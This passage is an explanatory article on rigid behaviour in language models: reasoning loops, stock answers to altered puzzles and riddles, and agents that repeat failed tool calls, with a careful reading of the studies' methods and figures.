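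Better training data might address the cause. In his guide to repetition loops, Sebastian Raschka recommends checking for duplicated records and formulaic responses, both of which can make repetitive text more probable. Xu and colleagues trained a model on repeated sentences and penalised it unless the sentences became less probable with each copy. This reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Pipis and colleagues suggest adding short hints to the teacher's solutions where the student struggles, but they did not test this. In the second map task, they changed the training routes to favour unvisited branches, and the network then reached the goal on every map under greedy decoding without visiting any branch twice.

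### How often do the strongest models loop?

Individual transcripts show that a model can loop, but not how often it does. Researchers usually pick these transcripts because they contain loops, as with the two OpenThinker3 responses above. Measured rates are more useful, but many come from prompts designed to cause loops.

Duan and colleagues tested the two strongest models in the table above, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. With reasoning on, each looped on about 5 percent of the 700 problems, almost always by repeating digits. Neither looped on AIME problems or on a sample of 200 graduate-level questions. Both models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are considerably more capable. These rates are therefore at best a rough guide to how often newer models loop.

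The 2026 measurements from Liquid AI and from Lazaridis and colleagues show that loops remain common in some recent open models. With reasoning switched off, the smallest Gemma 4 model looped in seven of eight attempts to list the constellations, the highest rate measured. The tested models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the prompts were known to cause trouble, so the figures do not indicate how often a typical user of a leading model would see a loop.

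### When the cue is the model's own text

A loop that has settled into exact repetition fits the definition of a fixed routine fairly well. Earlier copies of a sentence act as the cue, and the model writes another copy whether or not it helps to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues' hand-written repetitions are comparable to Tinbergen's dummies because they produced the response without the events that normally precede it.

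Pipis and colleagues ran a similar test in which a teacher model continued text written by its student. In the problem about numbers divisible by 22, the student eventually got past its contradiction but then fell into a second loop, repeating the same few sums. When the teacher continued from that second loop, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck in it too. But the teacher always found the mistake and solved the problem when it started from the point where the student had first reached the contradiction. Repetitive text alone therefore does not determine whether a model gets stuck.

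A looping model computes each token from the whole context, so its routine is not an open-loop policy. But the only new text in that context is the model's own output, and each copy of the repeated text cues the next. Fabre, by contrast, had to move the cricket each time to make his wasp start again.

Changing the text can break the loop. When Xie and colleagues' system removed the repeated text and prompted the model to finish, the model usually did, though some responses fell back into loops. Because the system made both changes at once, the result does not show which one matters. An experimenter could test each separately.

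Text loops also differ from the goose's egg-rolling, which is always the same movement. Almost any sentence can become a loop, so the model has learned a general tendency to continue patterns, which is often useful. The earlier stage, in which a model goes over the same idea in different words, is less clearly a routine. In the divisibility problem, the student returned to the same contradiction several times but eventually changed its approach.

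None of these experiments shows how a model responds to new evidence that repetition isn't working, because nothing from outside enters the text during a loop. A language model that uses tools can receive such evidence, such as an error message each time it repeats a failed call.

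## Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

A question that resembles one the solver has answered many times can act as a cue, as repeated text does in a loop. Psychologists showed this in people long before language models existed.

### Luchins's water jars

In experiments published in 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, the way to get 100 is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

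B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − (2 × 3) = 100.

After using this formula on several problems, people got some that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the practised formula still works, but so does A − C. Using the formula here is not a mistake, and it saves looking for something better. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, however, the formula gives 42, and only A − C works. 64 percent of people who had practised the formula failed this problem, compared with 5 percent of those who had not.

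Psychologists call this effect mental set, or *Einstellung* in German. *Einstellung defused* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn) defines it as applying a familiar strategy to new problems that have simpler solutions. More practice makes it worse (Crooks and McNeil, 2009, *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*), much as longer training makes a rat less sensitive to devaluation. But the set is easily disturbed. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) recounts that when Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found a short solution, so they had been able to find one already.

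Luchins controlled how much practice people had and could compare them with people who had none. Researchers who test language models rarely know how often a puzzle appeared in a model's training text, and they usually have no copy of the model trained without that puzzle. They therefore need other ways to show that a wrong answer comes from a remembered solution.

### A hundred lockers

In a well-known puzzle, 100 people walk past a row of 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one (opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open), and so on. A locker ends up open if its number has an odd number of divisors. Only square numbers do, so ten lockers are open at the end.

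Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, removed 98 of the people. Reworded slightly, the whole of the altered puzzle is:

> A row of 100 lockers is closed. One person walks past and opens them all. Another then closes every second locker, beginning with locker 2. How many are open now?

The answer is 50. One of Google's Gemini models answered 10, as it had for the original.

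The researchers altered 97 puzzles this way, making each one trivial with as small an edit as possible. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for failing them, as it was for the simplified Atari games. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 79 percent on the originals to 18 percent on the altered versions. The scores of two OpenAI reasoning models fell less, o1's from 87 to 60 percent and o3's from 88 to 74 percent.

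Four people also read the solutions. In 22 of its 97 solutions, o1 reached a wrong answer by reproducing the solution to the original puzzle almost exactly. Remembered material sometimes led to a right answer too, which scores alone would not have revealed. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. o1 correctly answered that they can, but never mentioned this pairing. It worked through the original proof of impossibility, found that the proof no longer ruled out maroon, and concluded that maroon must be possible.

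The scores do not measure how common such failures are. Puzzle writers were instructed to check that large models still gave the old solution and, if the models did not, to try a different edit. The collection therefore favours edits that the models of the time got wrong.

### The same logic in unfamiliar wording

A model might also fail an altered puzzle because it cannot do the simple reasoning the puzzle requires. To check this, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. If the familiar wording triggers the old solution, the rewritten puzzles should be easier.

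| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, in new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models tested did better with the new wording. But the researchers had used language models to write it, and kept a new version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. The altered puzzles were selected the opposite way, since their writers looked for edits that models got wrong. Both choices widen the gap between the last two columns, which for o1 is only about six puzzles.

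The comparison also lacks a fourth column for the original puzzles in new wording. If familiar wording prompts a model to recall a solution, disguising the puzzles should hurt performance on the originals and improve it on the altered versions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) provides some evidence for the first effect. It disguised well-known probability paradoxes without changing their structure, and many models did worse.

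The same study altered the Monty Hall problem to reverse its answer. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version, staying is better, but several models still answered "switch".

### Did the model think it was a typing mistake?

Someone who receives an odd version of a famous puzzle may reasonably suspect a copying error. A model that silently corrects the question and answers the original may be trying to help. If so, it is acting sensibly on a false belief, like the planner in the corridor when someone has secretly rewired the levers.

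*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found models openly rejecting the changed detail. One of its puzzles is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, which breed every month, but describes the first pair as "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits should never change. A reasoning model decided that the pair must be only temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci sequence. Another question stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model dismissed this as a typo.

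To test whether the model was treating the altered details as typos, Jang and colleagues added a sentence saying that the question contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions as written. They tried three versions of this sentence with Qwen3-32B. Its score rose from 30 percent to between 36 and 43 percent on altered AIME mathematics problems, and from 31 percent to between 32 and 41 percent on altered problems from another mathematics collection. Suspected typos may therefore explain some of the errors, but the researchers concluded that most of the rigidity remained.

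That conclusion depends on the altered problems being sound, and some are not. Of the six mathematical samples printed in the paper, two have wrong answers. One asks for every *x* that satisfies

(*x*² + 2*x* + 1) ÷ (*x*² − 1) = 2.

The answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another sample problem asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*) ÷ *ghi*, where the letters are the numbers 1 to 9 in some order and *a* to *f* are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) ÷ (7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84. A third asks for a least value that does not exist. A model that reasons correctly cannot arrive at a wrong answer key, whatever hint it is given, and a model that suspects an error in such a problem may be right.

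The puzzles are more reliable. In one, a car arrives at a car park that has infinitely many spaces and is only partly full, so the attendant only has to send it to an empty space. The hints were not tested on these puzzles, but some of the alterations are hard to mistake for typos. A typo could turn 13 chameleons into 15, but it could hardly remove 98 people from the locker puzzle.

### Did the model take in the change?

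A model might also miss the changed condition. To check for this, a tester can ask it to restate the problem before solving it. If it restates the change correctly and then gives the stock answer, it did not simply misread the question. But the request may itself change the result by drawing attention to the wording, as Luchins's warning "Don't be blind" did.

Jang and colleagues avoided this by checking the model's normal working. Another language model read the first 15 paragraphs and judged whether the solver had understood the question. They then calculated

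adjusted score = correct answers that showed understanding ÷ all answers that showed understanding.

With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B passed the check in 96 percent of its attempts at the puzzles, but only 38 percent of those attempts ended in the right answer. The judge was told to look for any part of the working that resembled the correct solution, which is not quite the same as checking whether the model understood the condition. If the judge was accurate, the model often started on the right solution and then abandoned it.

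Longer reasoning gave models more opportunity to do this. Qwen3-32B solved 68 percent of the puzzles with thinking off and 37 percent with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 73 to 53 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66 percent either way. For the mathematics problems, the researchers also compared each paragraph of the models' working with both the old and new solutions. When reasoning models answered wrongly, the share of paragraphs closer to the old solution grew as the working went on.

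Cutting the reasoning short is a poor remedy. Stopping Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 30 to 51 percent but lowered its score on the originals from 73 to 29 percent.

A model's answer can also mention a decisive fact and then explain it away. *MedEinst* (2026) examined wrong diagnoses by GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B in cases designed to suggest a familiar but incorrect answer. Some responses never mentioned the key evidence. Others mentioned it but settled on the most likely diagnosis without testing it properly. Responses from more advanced models such as GPT-5 sometimes invented a medical mechanism to make the evidence fit the diagnosis. Only the responses that never mentioned the evidence look much like a fixed routine that runs regardless of the circumstances.

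### When the old method stops working

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two new versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. The simple version has a different answer but the same method of solution. The hard version looks just as similar to the original problem, but the original method no longer works. This control separates the effect of changing the problem from the effect of changing the method.

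| Model | Original | Same method | Method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |

The strongest models still did well when the numbers changed, so they had not merely memorised answers. The drop in the last column is harder to interpret, because the researchers deliberately made those problems more difficult as well as different. A flexible solver would probably score lower on them too.

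The errors themselves are more useful. One original problem asks how likely it is that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are sitting together, and the answer is 1/12. The altered version chooses them in order and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle must now be chosen second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30 percent of its wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as if it were the old one.

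If models were repeating old answers, many of their wrong answers should match the answer to the original problem. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10 percent did. But a model can apply an old method and still get a different answer, so Huang and colleagues also read 20 errors from each of two models. They attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to remembered methods or assumptions. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that most of the failures had other causes, such as algebra mistakes or missed cases.

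One of their experiments resembles Luchins's design because it controls what the model has just seen. The researchers put the original problem and its solution before the hard version. This helped models solve many problems they had got wrong, but made them fail many they had got right. For most models, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

### People fall for it too

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice medical questions that hint at a familiar answer but include a fact that rules it out. In one, a patient is taking a drug that prevents blood clots, which often points to bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. GPT-4o's answer still allowed for a brain bleed. A human baseline can show whether the questions themselves are misleading.

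Five doctors averaged 66 percent, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 percent and o1 scored 48 percent. The doctors' score shows that the questions were answerable, but there were 20 that most of the doctors got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of these and reliably wrong on eight, so it sometimes accounted for the decisive fact when most of the doctors did not.

The test had no ordinary version of each question for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the models' errors came from the misleading hint. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the test measures mental set. They tested only models available by December 2024, plus DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month later.

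### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which follows from counting the days. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

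| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about 91 percent of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick. The wording alone does not explain this, because most people read the same questions literally and got them right.

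Some questions were still ambiguous. The researchers had planned to accept a single answer to each, but some of the original riddles also had valid literal answers, and some of the altered ones had valid inventive answers. They therefore accepted any answer that made logical sense, and the table uses those scores. The overall pattern was the same when only the planned answers counted.

The human comparison is less informative about flexibility because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no remembered solution to overcome, so they resemble Luchins's unpractised group, while the models resemble his practised one. People who knew the original riddles well might also have looked for the trick.

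A second check gives better evidence that memory was responsible. The researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model could recite a riddle, its odds of solving it were 1.43 times as high as when it could not, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. This pattern would not be expected if the models had merely misunderstood the questions. The result is a correlation, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways, but it is what one would expect if models that recognise a riddle also recall its original solution.

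### Which failures have gone?

Gemini 3.1 Pro largely overcame the problem on these riddles, and its score fell only seven points when the trick was removed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the original riddles but failed most of the altered ones.

None of the nine models used a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the test measured quick responses. The effect of more thinking is hard to predict. Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models generally did better than other models on altered puzzles, while Jang and colleagues found that switching on thinking often made a model worse. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested a related kind of misdirection by adding an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate economics exam. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode, although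 individual models varied widely.

The 2025 scores on the locker, infertile-rabbit and round-table puzzles come from models that developers have since replaced, so they do not show whether current models make the same mistakes. Newer models have become good at ordinary puzzles. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8 percent of 255 puzzles written by people, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1 percent. About a fifth of the puzzles dated from after the training data cutoff, so memory cannot account for all of this success. But the benchmark's puzzles were unaltered, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost every original riddle while failing seven in ten of the altered ones.

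## Language-model agents that repeat a failed tool call

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by searching files or sending messages. The software reports the result of each action, so the agent usually receives feedback when it is wrong, unlike a model that gives the old answer to an altered riddle.

The agent works in a cycle. First the model writes a tool call, a line of text that names a tool and gives the values to use with it. The software runs the call, then adds both the call and its result to the context:

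next context = context + call + result.

The model reads the new context and writes its next call.

In one run, a small model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the answer in a file. The conversion worked, and the model then wrote `write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`. The software could not read the last value and returned an error. The model wrote exactly the same call four more times, until it ran out of steps.

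The example comes from *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, August 2026). Gumaan measured whether a model is less likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. Developers add errors to the context because they expect this effect.

### Corrective gain

The study defines the corrective gain of a failure record as

*G* = log *P*(failed call | context before the attempt) − log *P*(failed call | context with the call and its error).

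The probability of a call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithms are natural. *G* is 2.3 if the record lowers the probability of the failed call from 0.10 to 0.01, and −2.3 if the record raises it from 0.01 to 0.10.

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan created the failing calls by adding a mistake to correct ones, such as a missing argument or a date in the wrong format. Every model therefore faced the same mistakes, which makes the models easier to compare, but the models had not made those mistakes themselves.

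The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4, or about −1.03 per token of the call. Recording the failure therefore multiplied the probability of each token by about e^1.03, or 2.8.

Gumaan compared the probabilities of four possible next calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their total probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

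| Model | Parameters | Share before | Share after | Exact repeats with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 490 million | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 600 million | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

The last column is a better guide to what an agent would do, because a model can write many calls besides those four. With greedy decoding, the models would have repeated the failed call verbatim in 19 percent of cases on average, but nearly all of these repeats came from the SmolLM2 family.

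Three of the models also repaired short Python programs, with real error messages from the interpreter. The gain was negative there too, at about −1 per token.

### The call's text and the failure message

A failure record contains the text of the call and a message that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The negative gain then splits into two parts:

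−*G* = effect of the call's text + effect of the failure message.

The first part is the change in log-probability when the call and the neutral reply enter the context. The second is the further change when the error replaces the neutral reply. On the office tasks, the first part averaged 14.5 and the second 2.8, so the presence of the call's text accounted for 83 percent of the total. This is the same tendency to copy earlier text that keeps reasoning models in loops.

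Copying also made the correct call more likely, since it usually shares most of its text with the failed one, but it raised the likelihood of the failed call far more. The tested call's log-probability was 13.7 lower when the context recorded the failure of a different wrong call instead of its own, so most of the effect depends on the call's own text. The effect also grows with each failure; a second identical failure raised the log-probability of another repeat by a further 3.3.

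The failure message made a repeat slightly less likely in program repair, as it should, but slightly more likely on the office tasks, perhaps because the error mentions the tool and its arguments again. Gumaan concludes that the problem lies in how the software records failures, not in the models' understanding of error messages.

That conclusion goes too far. If a model understood the error and acted on it, the error message would reduce repetition by more than copying increased it. No model showed this on the office tasks. A further comparison replaced the error with a message that the same call had succeeded. On average, the models were no less likely to repeat the call after the error than after the success message. So the models copy strongly and make little use of the information that the call failed, which is close to a fixed routine.

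### Changing what the model sees

Gumaan then let the 490-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model act freely on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. The software handled failures in six ways.

| What the software does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error (standard) | 42% | 31% | 29% |
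| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Describes the failure without quoting the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps the call but blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Describes the failure and blocks exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

The instruction not to repeat failed calls leaves the text of the call in the context, where the model can still copy it. In probability measurements on two of the models, the instruction barely changed the log-probability of a repeat (+0.07). A longer error message that named the right argument did not measurably help either. In the free runs, the instruction lowered the repeat rate somewhat, but 24 tasks are too few to rule out chance. The instruction also raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, though Gumaan leaves the reason open.

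Deleting the failed attempt, as earlier research on agents recommended, removes text that the model might copy, but it also restores the exact context in which the model made the mistake. Greedy decoding always produces the same output from the same context, so the model repeats the mistake. With sampling, it might write something else.

The high repeat rate after deletion is not evidence of a fixed routine, because the agent no longer has any record of the failure. The planner in the corridor is in the same position when someone secretly rewires the levers. Even a perfectly goal-directed agent would repeat the call if its choices were deterministic.

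The third remedy replaces the call with a short note from the software, such as "attempt 1 failed: create_event, an argument was badly formatted". The context then differs from the one before the attempt, and it contains no failed call to copy. This removed 76 percent of the effect across the six models. A note that said only "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well on the models tested with it, so the benefit came from leaving out the call. The diagnosis may still help the model write a better call, but sometimes a model needs the failed call to find the mistake.

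To block exact repeats, the software checks, as the model writes, whether the next token would complete a call that has already failed, and if so rules that token out. In the kilometres task, the model then wrote the same call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument, and these calls failed too.

Neither the notes nor the blocking helped the agent solve more tasks. Repetition was only one of its problems, since 18 percent of its actions were ordinary sentences instead of the tool calls the software required. A lower repeat rate therefore does not mean an agent has started to use feedback well.

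### Do larger models repeat failed calls?

Within each family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, the effect was weaker in larger models. For SmolLM2, the gain was −23.9 at 135 million parameters, −18.6 at 360 million and −13.9 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives values from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan rightly declines to treat the estimate as a prediction. The improvement came from weaker copying, and larger models did not make better use of the error message.

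Nobody seems to have measured corrective gain in a leading model, but studies of what larger models do after a failure have had mixed results. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on questions that required it to look up several facts. When the model chose one tool call at a time, it repeated a call with the same arguments in 30 to 45 percent of tasks. With a search tool that returned only the top result, the figure was 67 percent. The model often repeated calls that had failed or returned nothing.

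When the same model planned all its calls in advance, it repeated a call in only 2 to 6 percent of tasks under the normal settings. This does not necessarily mean that it used feedback better, because an agent that plans further ahead has fewer chances to react to a result.

Some larger models repeat failed calls too rarely. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When an error was temporary, such as a dropped connection, the right response was to repeat the call. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37 percent of these cases, and one of them never did.

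Woo and colleagues also found that removing the failed call can do harm. When they replaced the call and its error with a note describing the failure and what to do next, Llama models did badly at stopping when they should, such as after an error they could not fix. Keeping the original exchange and adding the note after it as a new user message avoided this problem. On a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, the added note raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On another benchmark it made no measurable difference.

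Gumaan's advice to leave out the failed call may therefore suit only very small models. But the two studies are not directly comparable. In their notes, Woo and colleagues quoted the failed call and told the model whether to repeat it, correct it or stop, so the scores in their study partly measure how well models follow those instructions.

### A puzzle that is easier with false reports

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) reports a case in which an agent did worse when it had accurate information about the results of its actions, whereas a goal-directed agent should do better. The agent had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part had two positions, and whether it could move depended on the positions of the others. The agent had to work out these dependencies by trying the parts, and it succeeded if it moved one particular part within 20 steps.

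In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1 chose the moves and a robot arm carried them out. The model solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials whether it received photographs, photographs with depth information or a perfect written description of the parts. It reached that success rate after 11 steps with plain photographs and after 15 with the perfect description. Misreadings may have helped, since the model misread the result of about 22 percent of its moves in the photographs and only 5 percent in the description.

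To test this, Zenkri and Brock simulated the puzzle with a different model, GPT-4o, and sometimes told the agent the opposite of what its move had done. They ran 30 trials at each error rate. With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 23 percent of trials. Success peaked at roughly two trials in three, about 2.85 times the original rate, when 40 percent of the reports were false, and fell at higher error rates.

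The researchers think the false reports broke up loops. When a part fails to move, nothing changes, so an accurate report is less likely than a false one to make the model choose differently. They counted a trial as containing a loop if any sequence of three or more moves appeared at least twice. About 80 percent of trials with accurate reports contained a loop, and this share was about 26 percent lower when 40 percent of the reports were false. Across the simulation, success fell as loops became more common, with a correlation of −0.69.

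Part of that correlation would exist even if loops did no harm, because a trial ends when the agent solves the puzzle, so a successful trial usually has fewer moves and fewer chances to repeat a sequence. A better test would be to break the loops without falsifying reports, for example by blocking repeated sequences, and check whether success rises. In Gumaan's runs, blocking repeated calls did not raise success, although the task and the model were different. It would also help to know how often random moves solve the puzzle, because false reports make an agent's choices more random.

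Zenkri and Brock treat the simulation as evidence for a possible mechanism, since the robot experiment used a different model. Both models came from OpenAI and are long out of date.

### Counting loops

Agent software often includes a simple loop detector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual methods: limiting the total number of steps, stopping the agent when it makes the same call a certain number of times, and intervening when nothing has changed for several steps.

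In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues report tests of agents by government AI institutes from several countries. Two open models, labelled E and F, tried to find hidden strings of text in hacking exercises. The researchers counted a run as repetitive if the agent made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row. This happened in 28.9 percent of Model E's runs and 12.4 percent of Model F's.

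Yet Model E solved about 68 percent of the exercises on the easier benchmark, compared with 57 percent for Model F. Model F gave up in about 40 percent of its failed runs, compared with less than 10 percent for Model E. An agent that gives up early has less time to repeat itself, so Model F's lower loop count doesn't prove that it responds better to failure.

The rule also misses an agent that alternates between two calls. *TIDE* (2026) defines a measure, the loop ratio, that should catch this. It follows the state of the environment, such as the agent's position on a grid. A cycle is a sequence of actions that brings the environment back to an earlier state, or a single action that changes nothing. The first time through a cycle does not count against the agent, because trying something and coming back can be a sensible way to explore. If the agent immediately repeats the same cycle, the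 repeated actions count:

loop ratio = actions in repeated cycles ÷ all actions.

Suppose an agent takes ten actions on a grid.

| Actions | What happens | Actions that count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: right, left | Returns to its starting square | 0 |
| 3–4: right, left | Returns to its starting square again | 2 |
| 5: up | Reaches a square below a wall | 0 |
| 6: up | Hits the wall and stays put | 0 |
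| 7–9: up, up, up | Hits the wall three more times | 3 |
| 10: right | Reaches a new square | 0 |

The loop ratio is (2 + 3)/10, or 50 percent. The three-in-a-row rule would notice the agent hitting the wall but not the movement right and left. (The pseudocode printed in the paper would miss that movement too, because it forgets each cycle as soon as an overlapping one ends. If the researchers' software works the same way, the published ratios count only repeated actions that change nothing.)

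Across five text-based tasks, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never had a ratio above 0.2 percent, but the much smaller Mistral-7B reached 63 percent in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. Agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen looped more. In one set of phone tasks, an agent with 7 billion parameters had a ratio of 45 percent. Many loops in screen tasks were repeated clicks, perhaps because the agent kept missing the button it was trying to press.

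A low loop ratio does not guarantee success. In FrozenLake, Llama-3.1-8B had a loop ratio of 5 percent and solved 12 percent of the games, while Qwen3-4B had a loop ratio of 32 percent and solved 59 percent.

### When repeating a call is right

Repeating a call is sometimes correct. An agent waiting for a long calculation may have to check several times whether the calculation has finished, which programmers call polling. A rule that compares only the calls will count polling as a loop. Seah and colleagues' example of a repetitive agent may be a similar false alarm, because the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which in a text adventure could be three separate moves.

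*DeLoop* (2026) avoids some false alarms by counting a step as a repeat only if the call, its arguments and the returned result all match an earlier step. In its example, an agent has to count clusters of servers by finding an unvisited server and marking it as visited. The agent searches three times without marking the server it has found, so it gets the same coordinates each time and the last two searches add nothing. The test would not flag polling that returns "40 percent done" and then "60 percent done", but it would flag polling that returns "still running" twice, even though waiting may be the right thing to do.

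Whether an agent should repeat a failed call depends on the error. In Woo and colleagues' examples, the agent should try again if a service is temporarily unavailable, fill in the argument if it was empty, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

A timeout is harder to deal with, because the action may have succeeded before the reply was lost. An agent that retries a payment could pay twice, while one that repeats a search risks much less. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes software that checks whether the action has already had its intended effect and lets the agent retry only if it has not.

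Faults outside the model can also cause repetition. In the hacking exercises, a keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or failed connections in 40 percent of Model F's failed runs and 13 percent of Model E's. Other loops come from the agent's own software. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit. In one project, the software asks the model for a plan and keeps asking until the plan is in the right format. The model may write something different every time, so the loop is not evidence about the model's policy.

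### What happens after a loop starts

Capable agents also repeat themselves, so it is useful to know whether they escape these loops. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, measured this in a game where a model has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. At each step the model sees the available links and a list of the pages it has visited, and it has 30 steps to reach the target.

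The researchers say that a game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once. They then calculate

loop frequency = games with a loop ÷ all games,

recovery rate = solved games with a loop ÷ games with a loop.

On the medium-difficulty games, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B had the same loop frequency, 0.73, but different recovery rates, 0.29 for Kimi K2 and 0.17 for Llama. At these rates, each model would loop in about 110 of 150 games, and Kimi K2 would go on to win about 32 of those and Llama about 19.

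Loop frequency is also a poor measure of rigidity in this game, because going back to a page and choosing a different link is often sensible. Models with more loops won fewer games, which is unsurprising because a model that loses has made all 30 moves and would have had to reach a new page every time to avoid a loop.

Recovery from a loop becomes rarer as the game gets harder. Gemini 3 looped in 13 percent of easy games and won 62 percent of those, but it looped in 86 percent of hard games and won 10 percent of those. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning written by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models nearly always mentioned that they were revisiting a page, but they often kept alternating between the same pages.

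In one game, Gemini 3 chose the link to Athens from the page on the Parthenon at step 9 and again at step 15, with much the same reasoning. When it was back on the Parthenon page at step 26, it wrote that it was stuck in a loop around Athens, chose Ephesus instead and went on to win. A detector that stopped the agent at the first repeated choice would have recorded a failure.

The recovery rate is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on how many steps remain when the loop starts and how hard the rest of the task is, and because an agent may escape the loop by luck. Comparing an agent's next action after different results would isolate its response to feedback more directly. An experimenter could stop an agent just after a call, then continue from that point several times with a different result each time. An agent that uses the result should repeat the call after a temporary fault,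 correct it after a missing-argument error, stop after a refusal of permission and move on after a success. A fixed routine would produce the same call every time.

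## Scoring how goal-directed a language-model agent is

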